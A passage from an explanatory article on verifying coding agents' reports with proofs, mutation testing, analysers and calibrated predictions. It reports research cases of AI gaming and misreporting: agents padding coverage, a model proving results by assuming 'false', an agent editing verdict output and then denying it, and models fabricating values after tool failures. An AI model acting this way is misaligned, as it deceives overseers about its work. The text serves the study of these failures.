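A formal proof removes the limit that Dijkstra described, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. If the shop's specification required free delivery for orders of 50 or more, a proof could show that `shipping_fee` satisfied it, but the shop would still lose 5 on each order of exactly 50.

Mutation testing can show how much a specification leaves open. In Philipp (2026), *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, coding agents wrote programs with machine-checked proofs, and a mutation tool then made 500 small changes to the verified code. The verifier replaced the tests, so a mutant counted as killed if its proof failed. Eight mutants didn't compile, and the verifier killed 396 of the other 492 (80.5%).

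An agent classified the 96 surviving mutants, judging that ten behaved like the original program and another 32 only made it stricter. Many of the programs check proofs that a logical formula has no solution. Their specification requires every proof they accept to be valid, but it doesn't require them to accept any valid proof, so a useless checker that rejected everything would satisfy it.

Another 25 survivors changed code that reads in proofs, where a later step would catch an error. The specification was missing or too loose in 19 example functions, and it did not define the starting state in 5 cases. The last 5 survivors affected how the program reports its verdict. One passed verification even though two swapped commands made a checker print "verified" for every proof it had rejected. After the agents extended verification to the reporting step, the verifier killed all 23 mutants of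 that step.

A surviving mutant therefore shows which behaviour the specification allows, and a person can decide whether it should. Mutation testing can't expose a specification that is precise but wrong. Under the shop's mistaken specification, the verifier would kill the mutant with `>`, even though that mutant is the program the shop wanted. Philipp concludes that people have to review whether a specification matches the intent, because no proof can establish that it does.

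A proof can also succeed because the program and the specification share a source. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the numeric eligibility criteria of clinical trials into a logical specification, and another write a program to satisfy it. When both received the same list of extracted facts, verification succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the verifier caught every mutant. When two copies of GPT-4.1-mini read the original text separately, they agreed on only 59.3% of 91 documents.

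The experiment's design caused some of that disagreement, because one prompt specified a literal reading and the other the clinical intent. The model is also old, although a newer pair of different models agreed even less often, at 34.4%. Still, the 50 successful proofs in the first version gave no evidence that the extracted facts were right, because neither model had an opportunity to interpret the text differently.

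### When a checker finds nothing

If a checker finds no counterexample, the value of that result depends on which errors the checker would have caught. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined the simulated tools that agents use in benchmarks. For each tool, they wrote a contract that listed the conditions for a valid call and its expected effects, based mainly on the tool's documentation. A program then called the tool and compared the outcome with the contract.

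This checker was tested on mutated versions of a toy domain. In 229 cases, a mutation changed how a tool behaved, and the checker missed 225 of them. In 119 of those, the contract had no clause about the changed behaviour. In another 86, it had one, but none of the checker's trial calls exposed the change. The checker crashed on the other 20.

One toy domain can't establish how often contract checkers miss faults in general, but the two main causes also apply to tests. A test suite misses a fault if nobody wrote down the rule, or if no test creates the conditions in which the fault matters. Coverage can help find untested conditions. Mutation testing can sometimes help find an unwritten rule, but only if the code already implements the rule and a mutant breaks it. If the shop wanted a surcharge for islands and the agent forgot it, there would be no surcharge code to mutate.

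The checker's flags were more dependable. All 25 that it raised on planted faults and harmless rewrites were correct, but it also flagged 2 of 5 inputs designed to look like faults.

The audit also found that a claim could match all of an agent's records and still be false. MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's electronic records. When an agent sends a change to a patient's record, the simulator returns the message "accepted and executed successfully" but never changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. If the agent reported that it had updated the record, its report would match its logs. The benchmark's grader also relies on the success message, so only reading the record again would show that nothing had changed.

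### When a score becomes the agent's target

All the scores described so far are weaker evidence if the agent was trying to raise them. Economists and computer scientists know this problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less informative once it is a target. Sion and April explain it by comparing two sets of programs, those that pass the visible tests and those that satisfy the specification. The first set is far larger, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. An agent that stops as soon as the visible tests pass may stop at any program in it. They measure the difference as:

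Evaluation gap = Pr(pass the visible tests) − Pr(pass the hidden tests)

The gap was zero for their three services, but they cite research on larger systems in which agents passed nearly all the visible tests and failed hidden ones, sometimes because the program had memorised the test inputs.

The shortcuts described earlier, such as excluding code from the coverage count or copying the program's outputs into assertions, raise a score without making the tests a better check. A call graph can also look cleaner if the code makes calls in ways the analyser doesn't detect. An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. If it is told to reach 90%, these shortcuts may simply be faster than finding out what the customer wanted.

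Models can cheat on proofs too. Philipp cites earlier work in which a model learned to satisfy a verifier by adding the assumption `false`, from which any statement follows. In tests of Philipp's own system, seven kinds of empty test, including a skipped test and one that compared a file with itself, passed the automatic checks until a check for them was added. One agent, told to cheat on the checks, changed the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

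Training agents to write accurate reports could create another such target. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector of false claims may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's environment. It learned to add assurances of success to its output, and a model judge then gave it higher scores even though its predictions were no more accurate.

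The same pressure can lead a model to test its code better when the final check is hidden. The model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that had tested only anonymous functions was then trained with a grader it couldn't see. After that training, it first tested the named example from the specification, then tried other forms that might prove its reading wrong. The study's explanation is that a model that can't see the grader gets its best evidence about its score from its own tests of the stated requirements.

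Sion and April's design also hides the verifier's tests from the builder. When a test fails, the builder learns the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated, but doesn't see the test code. This makes it harder to write a program that fits only the tests. But the hidden tests also need expected values, and if the shop's specification doesn't define what happens at exactly 50, somebody has to ask the shop.

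## How can a tool's result be combined with a model's prediction?

A mutation tool can list the mutants that survive the shop's tests, but it can't determine which are equivalent. A call-graph tool may find no function behind `rule(...)`, although a person reading the code would soon notice the dictionary. A language model can often make a good guess at both, but if its guess settles the verdict, the check is only as reliable as the model. A system that combines a tool with a model therefore has to limit the effect of a bad guess.

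### The model writes the context and the analyser decides

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that sorts through static analysers' warnings about Android's device drivers. Static analysers produce many of these warnings, and most are false alarms. One run that triggers the error is enough to confirm a warning, but dismissing the warning is a "none" claim, that no run could ever trigger the error.

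The analyser Eva can establish such a claim, because it calculates a range that includes every value a variable could hold. Analysing a whole kernel that precisely is impractical, so EVIDENT has a model write a harness, a small C program that sets up the data one piece of driver code needs and then calls it. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva shows that the error can't happen in the harness. Otherwise the warning stays on the list for a person to read.

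A bug in one driver shows why the model shouldn't decide. The driver rejects any count above 16, stores the 64-bit count in a 32-bit variable, and then copies that many values from the user into an array with 16 places. A user can send −(2<sup>32</sup> − 17), which passes the check because it is below 16. Stored in 32 bits, it becomes 17, so the driver writes past the end of the array. The check makes the code look safe, and an earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer had both overlooked the bug.

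A harness doesn't remove the danger, because the model can build the same mistake into it. If the harness allowed only counts from 0 to 16, Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, and the real bug would disappear from the list. Similarly, if a harness for the shop's `quote` function put every order on the standard scheme, an analyser could correctly conclude that nothing in it calls `legacy_fee`.

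EVIDENT therefore makes the model leave each relevant number free to take any value its type allows, and then checks three things:

1. The setup code has not narrowed those numbers before the driver code starts.
2. Eva reaches the statement that the warning is about.
3. Eva has not skipped a step on the route that the original warning described.

If a check fails, the model gets the details and tries to repair the harness. If it can't, the warning stays on the list as unresolved.

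Li and colleagues tried EVIDENT on 200 real warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and with the coding agent Codex, both of which let the model decide. All four rows below used GPT-5.5:

| System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
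| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy because a false alarm left on the list lowers accuracy as much as a hidden bug does. A reviewer would have 98 warnings to read after EVIDENT and 59 after BugLens. Of the 39 extra warnings, 14 are real bugs, so the extra reading seems worthwhile.

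With three other models, EVIDENT dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms and still didn't dismiss any real bugs. With the weakest of them, GPT-5.4 mini, it left 47 warnings unresolved, compared with one with GPT-5.5. On these warnings, a weaker model made EVIDENT less useful without making it less safe.

Li and colleagues also loosened the design one part at a time. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the system dismissed 116 false alarms but also 9 real bugs. With full input ranges but still no checks, it dismissed 99 false alarms and 1 real bug. In another version, they kept the finished harnesses and Eva's results but gave GPT-5.5 the final decision. It dismissed 98 false alarms and 4 real bugs, which is worse than Eva alone on both counts. For three of those four bugs, the model had reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers.

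EVIDENT hid none of the 40 real bugs, which is encouraging but not a guarantee. If it hid one real bug in 20 on average, a sample of 40 would still show no such error about 13% of the time. One detector supplied 39 of the 40 bugs, and Li and colleagues developed their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with harnesses from a different model. The checks also cover only known kinds of mistake and can't prove that a harness preserves every run that matters.

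A harness can also be too permissive. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI-generated report of a security flaw in curl, a program for transferring data. According to the report, copying some text could overflow a 40-byte buffer. The code checks the length first, so an overflow can happen only if the function that supplies the text gives the wrong length or leaves out the marker that ends the text. The paper shows that someone could write a replacement for that function that compiles and causes the overflow. The real function does neither, so the demonstration would refute a claim only about the modified program. The paper's method builds such programs to expose what a model's bug report assumes about code the model wasn't given.

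A false bug report is usually easier to catch than a hidden bug, because someone can compare the harness with the real code, but no one rechecks a warning once it has been removed from the list.

### The model judges what the tests can't settle

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, Meta's system for strengthening tests. Llama 3.1 70B creates mutants by planting privacy faults in a program, and ordinary software discards any that don't build or that the existing tests already catch. The model judges whether each remaining mutant is equivalent to the original program. ACH then asks the model for a new test, and keeps it only if it passes consistently on the original and fails on the mutant.

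The company ran ACH on 10,795 classes and generated 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. About a quarter of these were textually identical to the original. The model classified 1,016 of the rest as equivalent and 4,660 as not equivalent, and returned no answer for 1,173. ACH produced 571 new tests, 277 of which added no line coverage and would have seemed worthless if judged by coverage alone. In later reviews, engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they examined.

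To measure the equivalence judgements, Foster and colleagues classified 381 mutants by hand. Precision here is the share of the model's "equivalent" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants it found:

| Counting rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out mutants on which the model gave no answer | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Treat no answer as "equivalent" | 0.79 | 0.47 |
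| Also count mutants identical to the original | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Also strip out comments that the model added | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement further down the table does not come from the model's judgement. The third row adds 96 mutants that a simple text comparison can identify. The fourth deals with cases where the model planted a "fault" by writing only a comment, such as one announcing a bug that skips a check on inactive users. The code hadn't changed, but the comment could lead the judging model to treat it as changed. Foster and colleagues attribute the high final figures to the kind of mutants involved rather than to great skill at judging equivalence. Their human assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381.

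The model's mistakes in these judgements do little harm in ACH. If the model wrongly judges a mutant killable, ACH wastes some computing time trying to kill it. If the model wrongly judges a mutant equivalent, ACH loses a possible test. Neither mistake gives an engineer a useless test, because a test that fails on the mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent.

The same judgement is more dangerous in a mutation score. The shop agent's two tests killed 2 of 6 non-equivalent mutants, or 33%. If a model wrongly judged the four survivors equivalent, the score would rise to 2 of 2, or 100%, and the agent's claim would seem to pass. It's safer to publish the score both with and without the doubtful mutants, and to refute a claim only with a survivor that someone has shown to be a real fault.

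A larger study, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), found that small models trained to detect equivalent mutants did much better than general models given a prompt. The study used 3,302 Java and 1,088 C mutants, with half of each set for training and the other half for testing.

| Model and method | Java precision | Java recall | C precision | C recall |
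|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, trained on the task | 94.3% | 81.8% | 85.9% | 91.9% |
| CodeT5+, trained on the task | 89.3% | 82.8% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 67.4% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with Meta's because Shu and colleagues calculated precision and recall separately for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, then averaged the two. A program that always gave the same answer would have an average recall of 50%, and GPT-4 did little better than that. Averaged the same way, the Meta detector's recall of 47% would be about 70%, though it was tested on different and probably easier mutants.

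The last row uses a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to current models. The trained models may also look better than they would in practice. Shu and colleagues split the mutants at random rather than by program, and all the mutants come from 37 programs, so the models had probably trained on other mutants of the functions they were tested on. About 83% of the C mutants were equivalent, a far higher share than a mutation tool would normally produce.

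If the original and the mutant compile to the same machine code, they are equivalent, so a compiler can settle some cases without a model. This method scored badly in the study, partly because Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as an error. It still makes sense to run it first and leave the remaining mutants to a model, because anyone can reproduce a match between the compiled programs.

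### Fixed rules for joining evidence

Some claims have several kinds of evidence, such as a model's reading of the code, a call graph and a recorded run. *Agentic Interpretation: Lattice-Structured Evidence for LLM-Based Program Analysis* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for combining such evidence. This paper is separate from He and colleagues' paper on AGINT, which has the same main title. Each claim has one grade for the evidence that supports it and another for the evidence against it, and each grade can be none, weak or strong. When new evidence arrives, each grade becomes the higher of its old and new values. This operation is called a join, written ⊔.

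In their worked example, with invented software, a program that handles payments relies on an outside library to read incoming requests. A model first looks through the library's documentation, finds nothing wrong and records weak support for the claim that the library is safe. Later steps reveal that the payment code does no checks of its own, so the system sends the model back to search for a particular kind of attack. This time it finds a published security warning about the library, which is strong evidence against the claim:

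(weak, none) ⊔ (none, strong) = (weak, strong)

The result records both the documentation and the warning. The documentation doesn't cancel out the warning, and having both doesn't mean that the claim is half true. Finding the same documentation again would change nothing, so a model can't build strong support by repeating a weak argument. Each claim's grades can rise at most four times in total, so the process must end if the number of claims is limited.

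Combining evidence can overstate it if the system also records how trustworthy each piece is. Suppose a model argues strongly that `legacy_fee` was unused, and a call-graph tool finds no caller, which is weak support because the graph may be missing edges. The model's evidence is (strong, model only) and the tool's is (weak, checked). Taking the higher value of each part gives (strong, checked), even though the only checked evidence is weak.

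Mitchell and Wang avoid this by keeping a separate grade for each level of trust. They use five levels, from a model's unsupported judgement up to evidence that a tool, a person or an inspection of the source has checked. Here are the lowest and highest levels for `legacy_fee`, after someone has also recorded an order that calls it:

| Evidence admitted | Support for "unused" | Evidence against |
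|---|---|---|
| Everything, including a model's opinion | Strong | Strong |
| Checked evidence only | Weak | Strong |

A reader who accepts only checked evidence can see weak evidence that the function is unused and strong evidence that it is called. The table still needs a rule for turning grades into a verdict. One recorded call should be enough to reject the claim that nothing calls the function, regardless of the evidence in the other column.

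Mitchell and Wang present a design and a worked example, but no working system or experiment. The model still decides what counts as weak or strong, and since grades can only rise, a mistaken "strong" stays unless the system has a separate way to withdraw evidence. The "checked" level also covers both recorded runs and inspections of the source, even though a recorded run is better evidence and a model may have done the inspection. AGINT's "witnessed" grade is stricter because it covers only runs that AGINT performed itself.

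### What a passing test adds

Grades show which evidence is stronger, but not how likely a claim is to be true. Bayes' rule answers that question if you can estimate three probabilities. The figures here are invented. Suppose an agent's fixes are right 70% of the time, and a right fix passes the tests with probability 0.98, since a test may itself be wrong or fail at random. Call the chance that a wrong fix passes *q*. After a pass, the probability that the fix is right is:

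P(right | pass) = (0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × *q*)

| Chance that a wrong fix passes (*q*) | Probability that the fix is right after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

If *q* is 1, the pass adds no information. A failure is much more informative. With *q* at 0.4, it lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.07. If the program behaves the same way every time, running the same tests again after a pass can't raise the probability above 0.85. Applying the formula again, as if the second pass were new evidence, would wrongly give 0.93.

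A team could estimate the starting figure of 0.7 from how often the agent's earlier fixes were right. *q* is harder to estimate, and the mutation score can be a misleading guide to it. If wrong fixes resembled mutants, tests that killed 60% of the mutants would let 40% of wrong fixes pass, so *q* would be 0.4. By the same reasoning, *q* would be 0 for the shop's five tests, which killed all six non-equivalent mutants. The formula would then give a probability of 1 that the fee is right, even though the function charges the wrong fee for an order of exactly 50.

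A wrong fix may correctly implement a misreading of the request, and some of the real bugs that Just and colleagues studied had no matching mutants. A mutation score also averages over many changes, some of which almost any test would catch.

When the same agent writes the fix and the tests, *q* is higher than the score suggests. Suppose half of the agent's wrong fixes come from misreading the request, and its tests repeat the misreading, so these fixes always pass. The other half are slips, of which the tests catch 90%. Then *q* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.81. If the agent keeps editing until its own tests pass, every wrong fix it delivers has passed, so *q* is 1 and the pass carries no information. Hidden tests based on the customer's request avoid both problems, provided the agent can't keep editing until they pass.

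### Scoring a prediction before the tool runs

Anyone who plans to use a model's probabilities in a verdict should first check how accurate they are. A tool makes this easy because the model can record its predictions before the tool runs. For each of the shop's six killable mutants, a model could estimate the probability that the agent's two original tests will kill it. The tool then records the outcome as 1 for killed or 0 for survived.

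The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

*N* is the number of predictions, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability and *o*<sub>i</sub> is the outcome. A lower score is better. Suppose the model relies on the agent's report and gives every mutant a 0.9 chance of being killed. Two are killed and four survive, so its score is (2 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 4 × 0.9<sup>2</sup>) / 6, or 0.54. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 for every mutant, which requires no information about them. A model that gave 0.8 to mutants 4 and 6, which the tests kill, and 0.2 to the rest would score 0.04.

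A low Brier score can be misleading if nearly all the outcomes are the same. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rainforest, where predicting a 95% chance of rain every day scores well without any knowledge of the weather. In the same way, if a test suite kills 95% of its mutants, saying 0.95 for each one scores 0.0475 but gives no help in finding the survivors. The skill score corrects for this:

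Skill score = 1 − Brier score / (*r*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of outcomes that were 1, and *r*(1 − *r*) is the Brier score of someone who always predicts *r*. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting *r*, and a negative score is worse. In the shop example, *r* is 1/3 and the reference score is 0.22. The model that predicted 0.9 every time has a skill score of −1.4, and the one that distinguished between the mutants has 0.82.

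*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured models' confidence in their code from the probabilities they assigned to the pieces of text they generated, then compared that confidence with whether the code passed its tests. Rescaling the confidence to fit past results reduced the Brier score substantially on two sets of programming tasks, but the skill scores stayed close to zero. The rescaling made the models less overconfident, but their confidence was hardly more useful than the average pass rate for predicting whether code would pass.

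*EET* (2026) reports a better result for confidence in finished patches. Its system asks a model to rate each patch from 0 to 100 and uses the rating to decide whether an agent can stop early. Depending on the agent and model, between 63.6% and 92.6% of patches rated above 90 passed, compared with 8.7% to 13.8% of those rated below 40. *EET* describes the ratings as reasonably well calibrated, which is generous because in the worst case more than a third of the patches rated above 90 failed. But the ratings separate promising patches from poor ones well enough to decide which to examine first. Judging a finished patch may also be easier than the task in the other study, where the confidence was a by-product of writing the code.

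### Predicting coverage, execution and mutants

A model can also try to predict a tool's whole output, so that nobody has to run the tool. *Fuzzwise* (2025) does this with coverage, for a program that generates test inputs. For each input, a model works through the code step by step and marks the lines it expects to run. *Fuzzwise* then calculates predicted coverage from the marks. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) sets a task closer to checking an agent's report. A model receives faulty functions and the tests that fail on them, and predicts which lines those tests run. It then writes a fix and predicts which lines of the fixed code the same tests will run. A coverage tool could score both predictions in seconds.

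Liu and Gao's results suggest that a model would probably predict correctly what happens when a function as small as `shipping_fee` runs, but running the function is quicker than asking the model. Predictions about whole projects are less reliable. Even with a structured argument, Ugare and Chandra's model misjudged one in nine difficult pairs of patches.

The case for prediction is stronger with mutants, because a full mutation run can take days. According to *WITNESS* (2025), early work on predictive mutation testing trained a classifier to predict whether a whole test suite would kill a mutant. Later systems, including *WITNESS*, predict whether each individual test would kill each mutant, which also helps developers decide which tests to run first. Some of these later systems use deep learning, and *WITNESS* argues that the computation they require and their complicated setup undermine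 the savings expected from prediction.

A model's predictions can shorten the search for a surviving mutant, but a predicted survivor can't refute an agent's claim until the tool confirms that it survives. If half of the mutants that a model predicts will survive actually do, finding a survivor takes two runs on average, compared with five for random picks when a fifth of all mutants survive. A wrong prediction only adds the time of one run.

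Using a model's prediction instead of running the tests is much less safe. If a model predicts that every mutant will die and nobody runs the tests, the claim that the tests are thorough has only been checked against the model's opinion.

### A single trust score?

Sion and April, whose study of separate verifiers appeared earlier, reject a single trust score because it would have no empirical basis. Someone with 30 agent reports to review might still reasonably want one score for each, to review the worst first.

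In the shop's report, branch coverage was 100%, the mutation score was 33%, and the claim about `legacy_fee` was false, which could be counted as 0%. The plain average is 44%, but giving coverage 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each raises the score to 83%. Nothing in the code or the tests shows which weights are right, and neither score includes the fee on an order of exactly 50, which nobody has measured. Averaging also lets good coverage make up for deleting a function that customers still need.

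One argument for a trust score is that a team can base its weights on data. The team could collect several hundred past reports, record each tool's results and whether the work later proved sound, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome. If the predictions had a positive skill score on reports not used in the fitting, the trust score would have an empirical basis. The *EET* results suggest that even a model's own rating can rank patches usefully.

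But such a score may not hold for other agents or tasks. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw confidence to the observed success rate. It fitted a separate curve for each combination of model, task, confidence measure and definition of correctness. A trust score would need to be fitted at least as carefully, because its inputs come from several tools and a new version of the agent could make the old curve wrong.

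The definition of success matters too. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) examined code in which models had a confidence of at least 0.8. According to the study, developers are probably most likely to use code without further review at that level. Far less than 80% of that code was secure. A score fitted to whether code passes its tests could mislead a team in the same way about whether the code is secure or whether the customer got the right fee.

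Sion and April's objection therefore seems right for any score whose weights someone has chosen by hand. A fitted score could still help a reviewer decide which report to open first. Once the report is open, the reviewer needs the separate results, because nobody can tell from a score of 44% that customers on the old scheme can no longer place an order.

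## Do models use a tool's evidence correctly?

A reviewer with 30 agent reports may ask a language model to interpret the separate results instead of reading them. EVIDENT's results got worse when GPT-5.5 could override the analyser, so it matters how a model treats evidence from a tool, especially when that evidence is wrong.

### The same code with true and false notes

Liu and Gao tested this with PrimeVul, a public collection of security flaws in C and C++ programs. For each flaw, it contains the vulnerable function and the same function after the developers fixed it. A model that understands the code should call the first vulnerable and the second safe. The study used 916 pairs, divided into four separate sets so that the researchers could develop ideas on one and test them on another.

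They wrote an analyser that finds risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array, and produces notes about each one. Some notes are assurances that a condition always holds when the program reaches the operation. Others are alarms about something that the function doesn't guarantee. The models then audited the same functions with different notes:

| Notes given to the model | Functions in the main set |
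|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All the analyser's notes, all true | 374 |
| Only true notes about operations that the fix affected | 189 |
| Only true alarms about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances that a vulnerable function contains the missing check | 83 |
| False alarms that a fixed function lacks a check that protects it | 97 |

In one pair, the vulnerable function used `pps_id` as an array index without checking that it wasn't negative. The false assurance was that line 12 made this check, but line 12 contained only `return -1;`, so reading the function was enough to refute the assurance.

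Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits. True notes hardly helped. For the two configurations that received all the analyser's notes, accuracy rose by two percentage points, and the 95% intervals included zero. This fits Liu and Gao's preliminary experiment, in which a model almost never misread the structure of a small program, so the notes probably contained little that the models couldn't get from the code.

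False assurances did more damage. Deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about them. It missed ten functions that it had caught with the true notes and caught one that it had missed (*p* = 0.012). In later tests of seven models, four lost between 13 and 19 points.

False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. On fixed functions, deepseek-chat was right 67% of the time with true notes and 79% with false alarms. After a false alarm, the model looked for the check that was reported missing and usually found it. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact and looked no further. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%.

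The models might have let false assurances through because false assurances are harder to refute. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check each note against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the difference seems to come from whether the model checks the notes. Difficulty may still play a part. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm about the fixed function in 48 pairs, but every false assurance about the vulnerable function in only 36. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no such check exists.

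The false assurances alone may not account for the whole 11-point drop, because each one replaced a true alarm about the same operation, and that alarm could have led the model to the flaw. True notes about the relevant operations raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions by 6 points compared with no notes, though that gain was not significant.

### Measuring trust in both directions

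Accuracy is a poor measure of how far a model trusts its notes. One of the models, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, so a false alarm had little room to push it further. Liu and Gao instead measured how far false notes move a model's verdicts towards what the notes claim:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

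Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on fixed functions

Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | With true notes | With false notes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions called safe | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | +0.15 |
| Fixed functions called vulnerable | 40 of 100 | 35 of 100 | −0.05 |

The false assurances moved 15 verdicts toward what they claimed, a shift of +0.15. The false alarms moved 5 verdicts away from what they claimed, a shift of −0.05, because the model looked for the check and found it. The asymmetry is the difference between the two shifts, 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20. An asymmetry of zero doesn't mean that a model handles false evidence well, because a gullible model that shifted by +0.15 in both cases would also have an asymmetry of zero.

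Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations. To test it, they wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running seven new models. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. On average, false assurances moved verdicts by +0.11 and false alarms by −0.06. They published this plan only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote it.

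The size of the effect varies by model and by sample. On the main set, qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and its accuracy barely changed. On 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered its detection of vulnerable functions from 89% to 78%. A team that tested qwen-plus only on the main set could have concluded that it was unaffected.

### A better prompt or a separate check

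It is unclear whether telling the model not to trust the notes helps. When Liu and Gao rewrote each assurance as a claim to verify, deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but they had picked this wording as the best of four on the same functions. On 192 new pairs, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.30).

Printing the source line beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing every assurance didn't help either, and when the notes were true, it lowered detection of vulnerable functions by 10 points.

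Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. In the first call, the model compares each note with the code and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audits the function using the confirmed notes, the unclear ones marked as such, and a list of the refuted ones. The procedure was fixed before it was run once on 300 unseen pairs. When the notes contained false assurances, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 54% to 66% (*p* = 0.002), and it did not fall when the notes were true. With false assurances, qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the gain was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

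The 12-point gain is larger than the harm it was meant to undo, since false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy on the same functions by only 6 points compared with true notes. The list of refuted notes may act as a hint. If the first call establishes that a claimed check doesn't exist, the second call starts with a pointer to the flaw. During development, leaving the refuted notes out gained 6 points and listing them gained 13, which fits this explanation. The experiment didn't include a tool's mistaken assurances about code that is actually safe, which would give no such hint.

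Another procedure had the model audit the function first, then see the notes and reconsider. It was the only procedure that made true notes measurably useful, adding 5 points on the development set. It did little to counter false assurances, and Liu and Gao didn't test it on the 300 unseen pairs.

### When the agent runs the tool itself

Liu and Gao put the notes in the prompt, whereas a coding agent usually runs a tool and reads its output. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built FaithDetector, studied models that run a tool themselves. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool that runs code, then secretly altered the numbers in the tool's output. In the main version, they multiplied or divided the number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed its sign.

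The models put the wrong number in their final answer 35.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. The average was still 33.5% on problems that the models had solved correctly without the tool.

Many of the models detected a problem but rarely warned users about it. When the larger of two Qwen reasoning models gave the wrong number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. Across the arithmetic problems and a similar web search task, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning.

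Yang, Song and colleagues also gave six of the models the same wrong outputs as information from the user. The models adopted them 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when the outputs came from a tool call. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could use the tool, so the source of the outputs may not explain the whole difference. Still, an experiment that puts evidence in the prompt, as Liu and Gao's did, may not reliably show how an agent treats a result it has just obtained.

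Instructions helped more here than in Liu and Gao's study. When the prompt told the six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption of wrong outputs fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with correct outputs stayed near 100%. About three quarters of the errors remained. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a small study of 31 maths problems, likewise found that a compulsory review step recovered much of the accuracy that models lost to one corrupted result.

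The status label on a tool's result can affect a model's answer as much as the result's content does. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with lookup tools that always failed. When the tool returned "status: error", the model always reported the failure honestly. When the tool returned "status: ok" with the value blanked out, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest by the paper's definition, which covers unsupported values and invented reasons for not giving one. Across all kinds of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.87% when one added sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded.

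Those tools looked up records and didn't analyse code, but a test run that finds no tests could mislead a model in the same way if it exits with a success code. An explicit "unknown" would be the kind of signal that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well.

### What a passing check is taken to mean

A test that also passes on the faulty code is no evidence of a fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug in date formatting for different countries, then tests only that the function returns text.

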